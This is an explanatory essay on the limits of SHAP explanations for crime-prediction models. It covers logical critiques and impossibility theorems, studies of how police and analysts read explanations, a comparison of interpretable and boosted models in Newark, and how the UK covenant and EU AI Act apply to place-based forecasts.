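| Yes | No | 6 |
| No | Yes | 8 |
| No | No | 0 |

Suppose the four kinds of cell are equally common in the background, which makes the baseline 5. We want to explain the model's prediction of 6 for a cell with a shopping centre and high past theft. The average prediction is 6 if only the centre is known, and (6 + 8) / 2 = 7 if only past theft is known.

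The centre therefore adds 1 if it comes first and −1 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0. Past theft adds 2 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is +1. But with the centre present, the model predicts 6 whatever the level of past theft. By the logical definition, the centre is relevant and past theft is irrelevant, so the SHAP values rank them in the wrong order. The centre is also the only feature that would change the prediction if it changed alone. Without it, the model would predict 8.

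The same group has published several variations. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, prove that, for any number of features from four upwards, there are functions in which an irrelevant feature has the largest value. One of their examples amounts to an alarm that sounds only if a switch is on and exactly two of three other features are present. When all four are on, the three other features are enough to guarantee that the alarm stays silent, so the switch is irrelevant. SHAP nevertheless gives +0.17 to the switch and −0.12 to each of the others. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, use a small decision tree in which a case goes through four tests, although three of the four features are enough to determine the answer.

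One reply is that SHAP and the logical definition describe different things. SHAP explains why the prediction is 6 instead of the average, 5. The shopping centre gets +2 compared with the cells that have neither feature, −2 compared with the cells that have only high past theft, and 0 in each of the two comparisons with other shopping-centre cells. These average to zero, which is its SHAP value. Past theft gets +4 in the first comparison and 0 in the others. These values correctly describe differences between cells. In the alarm example, the plus sign on the switch correctly shows that it pushes towards an alarm, and the confusion arises when someone treats the longest bar as the reason for silence. Still, many readers would wrongly take the centre's zero to mean that the model ignores shopping centres.

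It is also unclear how often such reversals occur in trained models. For ten yes-or-no features, Huang and Marques-Silva's formula guarantees at least 2²⁴⁷ − 1 functions in which an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one, a tiny share of the 2¹⁰²⁴ possible functions. They describe the bound as loose, so the true share may be much larger. But counting possible functions can't show how often the problem would affect a crime model, because XGBoost doesn't draw functions at random. Létoffé and colleagues have answered a narrower objection, that the early examples all had discrete outputs, by constructing smooth functions with the same fault.

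### The corrected scores

Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's formula but replace the value function with one where v(S) is 1 if the features in S are sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. For the shopping-centre cell, v(S) is 1 whenever S includes the centre, so the centre gets a score of 1 and past theft gets 0. Under this rule, a feature gets a score of 0 exactly when it is irrelevant.

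These scores also have drawbacks. They add up to 1 instead of to a number of thefts, and they are never negative, so they can't show whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction. For a model that predicts numbers, the analyst also has to decide how far a prediction can move and still count as the same. A model with 500 trees will rarely give exactly the same number after an input changes, so with no tolerance almost every feature could count as relevant. In the example, a tolerance of 2 thefts makes 8 count as the same prediction as 6. High past theft is then sufficient too, and the scores change from 1 and 0 to one half each.

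The strict definition also lets the other features take any combination of values, including combinations that no real cell could have. Interventional SHAP has a similar weakness. Létoffé and colleagues offer a version that checks only a sample of cases. This can avoid impossible combinations, but its guarantees don't extend beyond the sample.

Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP scores with scores based on a logical definition of importance on several public datasets. They used a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top three features. Average agreement was between 0.69 and 0.84 for simple decision trees, but only between 0.05 and 0.43 for XGBoost models. The choice of score therefore matters in practice, but the comparison doesn't show which ranking is better unless one already accepts the logical definition. It also used general-purpose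 SHAP software instead of TreeSHAP, so approximation error may explain some of the disagreement. Létoffé and colleagues still want researchers to reassess the most significant published conclusions that rely on SHAP. For a crime study, a sensible first step would be to rerun the model with its top features changed.

### What a SHAP value reveals about a change

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether a feature's SHAP value alone is enough to tell how the model would respond to a change in that feature. Suppose three models predict thefts from the number of bars alone. Half the background cells have no bars and half have five, and the case to explain has five.

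| Model | No bars | Five bars | Six bars | Baseline | SHAP value at five bars | Effect of a sixth bar on the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 | 8 | 4 | +2 | +2 |
| B | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 | +2 | −2 |
| C | 10 | 6 | 8 | 8 | −2 | +2 |

Models A and B have the same SHAP value, but adding a sixth bar changes their predictions in opposite ways. It changes the predictions of models A and C in the same way, even though their SHAP values are opposite. The SHAP value compares five bars with the background, so it doesn't show how the prediction would change from five bars to six.

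The theorem generalises this example. Imagine a rule that looks at a SHAP value and guesses whether the prediction would rise or fall. Its sensitivity is its chance of recognising a rising model, in the worst case over all rising models, and its specificity is the same for falling ones. Under certain conditions, every such rule satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss scores one half on both measures, so no rule can guarantee a better combination than guessing. The proof constructs two models that differ near the case in the way the analyst wants to detect, then changes their predictions farther from the case until their SHAP values match.

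The conditions fit boosted trees only in part:

| Condition | Boosted-tree crime model |
|---|---|
| The method's values add up to the prediction minus the baseline, and features that don't interact get separate credit | Met by interventional SHAP |
| The feature can vary continuously around the case's own value | Met by distance or income; not by yes-or-no features |
| Some background cases lie outside the range of changes in question | Usually met |
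| Models of this type can take the shape in question near the case and follow sloping straight lines elsewhere | Not met exactly, because trees predict in steps |

The theorem as stated therefore doesn't cover XGBoost. This offers little reassurance, because a large boosted model can approximate a slope with many small steps, and models A, B and C are each a single tree with two splits. Bilodeau and colleagues also expect the proof to extend to features with enough distinct values, which would include many counts. SHAP values for yes-or-no features can still mislead, as they did for the shopping centre.

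Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, because a worst-case result doesn't show that SHAP usually misleads. They trained neural networks on five tabular datasets and changed each feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP did little better than guessing when used to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the prediction, or whether the model was sensitive to the feature at all. LIME sometimes did much better on these datasets, presumably because it examines how the model behaves near the case being explained. The experiments did not include tree models, so the size of the problem for a typical crime model is unknown.

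They recommend changing the feature and running the model again, which is a more direct test. For smooth models, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check ten features reliably. Boosted trees are easier to check because a prediction can change only at the cut-offs used in the splits. One run in each interval between cut-offs fully shows how one cell's prediction depends on one feature. For models A and B, this would show the difference at six bars. The analyst should change overlapping features together to avoid creating impossible cells.

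Plotting the SHAP values of many cells would also distinguish the two models, because cells with six bars would get +4 in model A and 0 in model B. But such plots become harder to read when features interact.

Günther and colleagues instead ask whether an explanation is informative, meaning that it rules out some pattern of predictions for other cases that the prediction alone left open. They prove that interventional SHAP is uninformative in this sense for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for trees of limited depth. A deep enough tree can isolate any finite set of other cases in tiny leaves, so it can predict anything for them without changing the SHAP values of the explained case.

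This test is demanding. SHAP fails it even for additive models, where its accounting works best, if each curve can have unlimited detail. Crime models usually have shallow trees, but 500 trees of depth 6 can together represent a very complicated function. The result is therefore a reason not to generalise from one cell's chart. If the model gave this cell +0.7 for past robberies, that does not by itself guarantee how it treats the cell next door.

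### How people read and use explanations

For most organisations, the evidence on how people read SHAP explanations is more worrying than the mathematical evidence. Kumar and colleagues describe a study by Kaur and co-authors (2020), who observed and surveyed data scientists using tools that included the SHAP library. Many participants did not understand what a SHAP analysis represents, yet they trusted it too much and used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. Since these participants work with models professionally, there is no reason to expect councillors or patrol commanders to do better without help.

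Readers also tend to accept charts that match what they already believe. Passi and Jackson (2018) watched a corporate data science team present a model to managers, who judged it useful as soon as they saw that some of the top features fitted their business intuition. When other features looked odd, a data scientist reminded them that models use "a lot of complex math" and may reveal things people don't fully understand. People who reason this way treat expected features as evidence for the model without treating odd ones as evidence against it. They would easily accept a crime model whose top features were bars and past robberies, even if it predicted badly.

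Tests of whether explanations help people catch errors have been discouraging. Weerts and co-authors (2019) found no evidence that SHAP helped users judge whether predictions were correct. In a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and co-authors (2018), participants given a clear model with few features were better at working out what it would predict but worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

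Beer and colleagues summarise a study of the Dutch police by Waardenburg and co-authors, in which intelligence officers acted as go-betweens for data scientists and the people who used the model's predictions. The intelligence officers were supposed to interpret the model, which was hard to understand, but they eventually replaced its predictions with their own. Tests of the model's accuracy would then no longer apply to what users received, whether the officers' judgement was better or worse than the model's. The study didn't examine SHAP, so it can't show whether a clearer explanation would have kept the model's output in use.

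Selten and co-authors (2023), also cited by Beer and colleagues, found that police officers tended to follow recommendations that matched their intuition. When a recommendation went against it, they rarely changed their minds, even with an explanation. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, so SHAP's mathematics can't account for the result. The finding suggests that a better method of dividing a prediction among its inputs would not be enough to change how officers use predictions.

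In the trial by Beer and colleagues, two of the four German analysts considered questions about the most and least important features relevant. But one analyst could not connect the tool's answers with their own idea of how the forecasts worked, and others said they would still need to ask the forecasting team. One wanted to know why the model had not flagged a certain area, which a chart for a flagged cell doesn't explain. With the tool, analysts could also see uncertainty that had been invisible when they received only a finished forecast. Beer and colleagues see this as a problem for the whole organisation, since someone must then take responsibility for that uncertainty.

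None of these studies gave SHAP charts of crime predictions to police officers or city officials, so the evidence for that case is indirect. An organisation could run its own small test by showing colleagues a chart, asking whether the prediction would fall if the nearest bar closed, and comparing their answers with the model's new prediction after editing the input to match.

### Three uses, three standards

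**Checking a model.** A developer who sees a suspicious bar can inspect the column, rerun the model or refit it without the feature. If nothing is wrong, the developer has lost an afternoon. Günther and colleagues likewise consider their negative results a minor problem for debugging and exploring data. The greater danger is false reassurance. The shopping centre had a SHAP value of zero although the prediction depended on it, so a short bar doesn't show that a feature is unimportant to the model. Kumar and colleagues list common developer questions, such as whether a column contains errors or whether dropping it would improve accuracy. SHAP may suggest where to look, but each of these questions needs its own test.

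Han makes the clearest argument that screening areas requires less of an explanation than deciding about an individual does. Han cites Cynthia Rudin's view that explanations added to a complex model are unreliable for high-stakes individual decisions, but argues that the guarantees of Shapley values are sufficient for screening areas in bulk. The study used a boosted-tree model to predict where home internet use falls short across 83,359 US census tracts. The 10% of tracts predicted to have the worst shortfalls contained 38.0% of the national shortfall. Choosing the poorest tracts instead would have captured 35.2%, and choosing with perfect knowledge would have captured 49.8%.

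This gain came from the predictions and would be the same without SHAP. Han then used SHAP to group tracts by what contributed to their predicted shortfall, such as low income and education or rural location and age. The case for lower standards is weaker here, because averaging over thousands of tracts reduces random error but doesn't remove a bias that affects them all. Han also describes the main contribution as the breakdown for each tract, which is an individual explanation repeated many times.

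The groups also depended partly on Han's choices. Using two groups scored best on a standard measure of fit, but Han chose three because they were easier to interpret. A different grouping method assigned many tracts differently. The top feature was income multiplied by education. When Han removed all such combined features, accuracy did not change, but two other features ranked highest. Han therefore presents the groups as a guide to what to investigate.

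A city could use SHAP in the same limited way, for example to decide whether a housing inspector or a lighting engineer should visit a high-risk area first. The visit would test the explanation, and a mistake would waste a morning. Using SHAP to direct patrols is riskier, because a wrong choice harms residents and the police may never learn that it was wrong.

**Justifying a decision.** Suppose residents ask why officers keep stopping people on their street, and the police answer with a SHAP chart. The residents can't rerun the model or see the background data. They probably want to know which facts were enough to put the street on the list and what would take it off. The logical critique and the impossibility theorem bear most directly on these questions. Günther and colleagues single out legal and safety-critical settings as those where uninformative explanations cause real trouble. A model's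 owner can also produce misleading explanations on purpose, so residents would need someone independent, with access to the model, to check the chart.

A more useful answer would make a claim that someone with access to the model could check, such as "with two fewer recorded burglaries last month, this street would not have been on the list". The police can test this by editing the input and rerunning the model. They would still have to justify sending patrols to streets with that many burglaries and explain what the officers were meant to do there.

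## Would a simpler model make SHAP unnecessary?

Residents who can't check a SHAP chart might be able to check a model simple enough to read directly. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged researchers to stop explaining "black box" models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. With a short scorecard or list of rules, an analyst can see how each input affects the prediction without calculating SHAP values.

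### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues that if a prediction can help to put someone in prison, that person needs to know how the model reached it and be able to point out mistakes. A separate explanation doesn't achieve this, because it can't match the model completely. If it did, nobody would need the original model. Rudin also argues that on tables with meaningful columns, readable models often predict about as well as complicated ones. For example, a few if-then rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial US tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Rudin concludes that nobody should use a black box for such decisions where a readable model performs as well.

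The objection to separate explanations applies more to LIME than to SHAP, because LIME explains a model through a simple stand-in that can misrepresent it. TreeSHAP's values are exact, but models with the same values can respond in opposite ways to the same change, as in the example of the sixth bar. So even a correct SHAP chart doesn't let a resident work out what the model would have predicted with a corrected input, whereas a scorecard would.

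The usual argument for complicated models is that they can be more accurate, and errors also harm people, whether the police miss a robbery or patrol a street for no reason. In the Beijing study of violence, boosted trees predicted far better than linear regression. This gap in accuracy varies from one problem to the next, so a police force would have to measure it on its own data.

### Eight models of crime in Newark

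Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana measured it for five types of crime in Newark. They compared XGBoost with three crime-mapping methods that analysts already use and four models that are easier to read:

- **Explainable boosting machine.** This adds up many small trees, as XGBoost does, but builds a separate curve for each feature. An analyst can plot every curve, although there are as many curves as features. It can also include joint effects of pairs of features.
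- **Ten-coefficient regression.** This is a lasso with a penalty strong enough to leave at most ten features. Each feature's value is multiplied by a coefficient, and the sum gives the log-odds of a crime.
- **Scorecard.** A program called FasterRisk, which Rudin helped to develop, chooses a few features and gives each a small whole number of points. A table converts the total into a risk.
- **Rule list.** A program called SIRUS grows a random forest, keeps the splits that occur most often and averages their predictions. One of its rules gives a risk of 3.4% if recent crime nearby is below a cut-off and 22.9% otherwise.

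The limit of ten follows Rudin and colleagues' suggestion about how many elements an untrained person can keep in mind. The printed models for aggravated assault and homicide are slightly shorter. The table shows how all eight models did on the test data for those crimes. For the last two columns, each model flags the 10% of rows with the highest predicted risk. A row is one cell in one month.

| Model | Contents | AUC | Share of rows with a crime that it flagged | Share of flagged rows with a crime |
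|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable boosting machine | A curve for each feature | 0.86 | 39% | 36% |
| XGBoost | 500 trees | 0.85 | 37% | 34% |
| Ten-coefficient regression | 8 coefficients | 0.84 | 33% | 30% |
| Scorecard | 8 items | 0.82 | 31% | 28% |
| Rule list | 9 rules | 0.82 | 31% | 28% |
| Kernel density | Recent crime in and around the cell, plus an average for each census tract | 0.80 | 32% | 29% |
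| Risk terrain modelling | Types of places in the cell | 0.77 | 28% | 26% |
| Moving average | The cell's crime over six months | 0.64 | 19% | 17% |

The explainable boosting machine, which an analyst can read curve by curve, was the most accurate model here. It also matched or beat XGBoost for the other four types of crime. The regression's AUC was 0.01 below XGBoost's for all five types. The rule list did worse on some crimes, with an AUC of 0.76 for theft compared with XGBoost's 0.83.

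Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is limited. The best model's AUC is 0.04 higher than the rule list's. This means that, given one random row with a crime and one without, the rule list ranks them in the wrong order 18% of the time and the best model 14% of the time. Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana interpret the gap as 4% more misclassified observations, but AUC doesn't measure the share of observations a model misclassifies.

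The gap looks larger when a force can patrol only a few places. If a force used the explainable boosting machine to flag 55 cells a month, about 20 would have an assault or homicide, compared with about 15 using the scorecard and five using random selection. Whether four or five more correct cells a month justify a less compact model depends on what officers do in the flagged cells.

Precision, the share of flagged rows that had a crime, is low for every model. Even the best one is wrong about nearly two-thirds of the rows it flags. The regression can find 92% of the rows with a crime, compared with 91% for XGBoost, but only by flagging about two-fifths of all rows. Of those flagged rows, 80% are false alarms. A readable model lets residents see why their street was flagged, but the street will probably have no assault that month.

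### A random split and some mismatched labels

Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana put 80% of the rows in the training set and 20% in the test set, but they don't explain how they chose which rows went where. The two sets have 31,565 and 7,891 rows. The total, 39,456, equals 822 cells times 48 months, although the paper describes a grid of 555 cells. With 822 cells, neither set can consist entirely of whole months or whole cells. This and the similar crime rates in the two sets suggest that they split the rows at random instead of holding back the latest months.

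With a random split, a model may train on a cell's records for March and May and then predict April, which is easier than forecasting. A flexible model could identify the cell by its census figures, which stay the same all year, and predict whatever was normal there in other months. Testing on later months might therefore lower the scores of XGBoost and the explainable boosting machine more than the scorecard's. The small gaps between the top models are also uncertain because the test set has only 716 rows with an assault or homicide, which gives each AUC a standard error of roughly 0.01.

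The labels of the census features are a more serious problem for interpreting the models. In the paper's list of variables, the column named "a_born_us" appears beside the label "In labor force, employed", and "a_population" appears beside "Median age (female)". Both the regression and the scorecard include a feature called "Born in US", but the paper doesn't make clear whether it measures birthplace, employment or something else. Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana draw conclusions about Newark's residents from these models, but such conclusions aren't justified until someone resolves the labels.

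Short models do make faults easier to find. The scorecard gives five points each to two particular cells, which shows that it has memorised two places. A chart of mean absolute SHAP would probably hide this, as it would hide the stadium. The conversion table goes up to 17 points, but no cell can score more than 12, because no cell can be both of those places. The scorecard also gives a cell with no points a risk of 27.6%, about three times the average rate of 9.3%. Its AUC may still be good, since AUC depends only on how the cells are ranked, but a commander shouldn't treat its percentages as real risks.

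### What a short model doesn't settle

SHAP adds almost nothing to the regression, because the SHAP values follow directly from the coefficients. The same is true of the scorecard, where each point adds about 0.48 to the log-odds, and of the curves of an explainable boosting machine without joint effects. An analyst can skip the SHAP calculation for all three models, but most of the problems with interpreting the result remain.

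Models with similar accuracy can rely on different features. The regression, the scorecard and the rule list have AUCs within 0.02 of each other, but a weighted sum of recent crime in the surrounding cells is the only feature that appears in all three. Rudin sees the existence of many good models as a reason to expect a simple one among them. But there may be several simple ones, and a city could choose among them, each with its own list of apparent reasons for its predictions. Refitting on different samples is as useful for checking these lists as it is for checking a SHAP ranking.

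The coefficients aren't causal effects either. The regression gives nearby crime a coefficient of 0.314. Another Newark regression, which also includes the cell's own past crime and an average for each census tract, gives a similar measure a coefficient of −0.031. The two measures cover different periods, and only the second includes the cell itself, so the signs can differ without either model being wrong. Neither coefficient measures what would happen if the police reduced nearby crime. Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana nevertheless suggest that practitioners can derive "policy lever[s]" from such models. They left out lawyers' offices, which predict some crimes well, because a city could do little with that information. Leaving out such a feature doesn't make the remaining ones causes, and some of them may be credited with its association with crime.

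Some of the complexity has also moved into the features. A ten-item model depends on an analyst to prepare useful combinations of columns, which XGBoost can find by itself. The scorecard's single line for nearby crime stands for a sum that gives less weight to crimes that are farther away or longer ago. The printed scorecard doesn't show how high this sum must be to earn a point, so an officer couldn't use the scorecard as it stands.

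People can misread simple models too. Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana call "Born in US" the most important coefficient in their regression, but in their table it is 0.071, well below the 0.314 for nearby crime. A reader can catch this mistake because the model has only eight numbers to compare. Catching it would be much harder in a model with 500 trees.

### The UK policing covenant

The UK's National Police Chiefs' Council published a Covenant for Using AI in Policing in 2023. Its six principles are that AI should be lawful, transparent, explainable, responsible, accountable and robust. Judd, Tansell and colleagues used two of these principles in *Statistical Crime Linkage* (2025) to grade models that predict whether the same person committed two crimes. They took "explainable" to mean that people can understand how a model reached its output, and "transparent" to mean that outside experts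 can examine, reproduce and test the model.

| Method | Explainable | Transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | Adequate | Adequate |
| Penalised regression, such as a lasso | Moderate | Adequate |
| Support vector machine | Limited | Moderate |
| Support vector machine with SHAP | Moderate | Moderate |
| Random forest | Adequate | Adequate |
| XGBoost | Adequate | Moderate |

A support vector machine finds the boundary that best separates two groups, here linked and unlinked pairs of crimes. Adding SHAP raised the model's grade for explainability but not for transparency, since a SHAP chart doesn't make the model easier to reproduce.

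The researchers, not the police chiefs, assigned these grades, and some are hard to defend. XGBoost adds up the outputs of many trees, and Judd and colleagues trained theirs for 300 rounds. They still rate it as adequately explainable because they believe it produces a single decision tree. They mark penalised regression down because it lacks the usual measures of statistical uncertainty. By their standard, Newark's 500-tree model would be more explainable than the regression with eight coefficients, the opposite of what Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana conclude.

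Judd and colleagues tested the methods on 61 solved cases of romance fraud, in which someone fakes a relationship to get money. These cases form 1,830 pairs, of which about 5% had the same suspect. The researchers recommend a support vector machine with SHAP, mainly because it found 15 of the 18 linked pairs in the test data. But it also flagged 190 of the 348 unlinked pairs, and its AUC was 0.4955, about the same as chance. Adding SHAP raised the model's grade but did not improve its predictions. Every method was also tuned on the test data, so finding 15 linked pairs may overstate how well the model would do on new cases.

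SHAP may not have been necessary, because the reported settings suggest that the recommended model is linear. A linear model would have one weight for each of the 51 features, and an analyst could read those weights directly.

### People and places under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats predictions about people much more strictly than predictions about places. It bans systems that rely solely on profiling or a personality assessment to predict whether someone will commit a crime. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone. Systems that also use verifiable facts about a person's past crimes can be legal but "high-risk", which means they must meet requirements such as accuracy, documentation and human oversight.

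Place-based forecasts appear to fall outside both categories. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the listed uses determine which stand-alone systems are high-risk. The draft's law enforcement examples exclude forecasts of where and when burglaries are likely if they don't point to identifiable people. That exclusion would cover SKALA's weekly burglary forecasts in Germany, and grids like Newark's if a European force used them.

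The exclusion no longer applies when a system also assesses specific people. If a police force combined a burglary map with a program that scored known offenders living nearby, and their joint output influenced decisions about individuals, the European Commission would treat the two as one system. An officer's review of the result would not by itself change the classification.

These guidelines are still a draft and aren't binding. The Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance-software company Secure Privacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the dates for the rules themselves in July 2026.

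| Type of system | Status | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts a person's offending solely from profiling or personality | Banned | Since 2 February 2025 |
| Assesses a person's risk of offending using verifiable facts as well | High-risk | Duties apply from 2 December 2027 |
| Assesses a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime | High-risk | Duties apply from 2 December 2027 |
| Forecasts crime by area, without assessing individuals | Not high-risk, according to the draft guidelines | No high-risk duties |

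Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make high-risk systems already in use by December 2027 compliant, unless a system's design changes significantly before then.

Article 86 of the Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that seriously affects them. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if a human made the final decision, according to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, an unofficial guide. Article 86 doesn't require SHAP or an interpretable model. A SHAP chart might help describe the system's role, but it can't explain why an officer acted on the score.

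Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, and the July amendment did not postpone it. But the rules that define high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear how much anyone can demand before then. On the draft reading, people whose street is on a patrol list because of a place-based forecast would not have this right even after that date. They would have to rely on other laws, or on the police force choosing to publish a model they can read.
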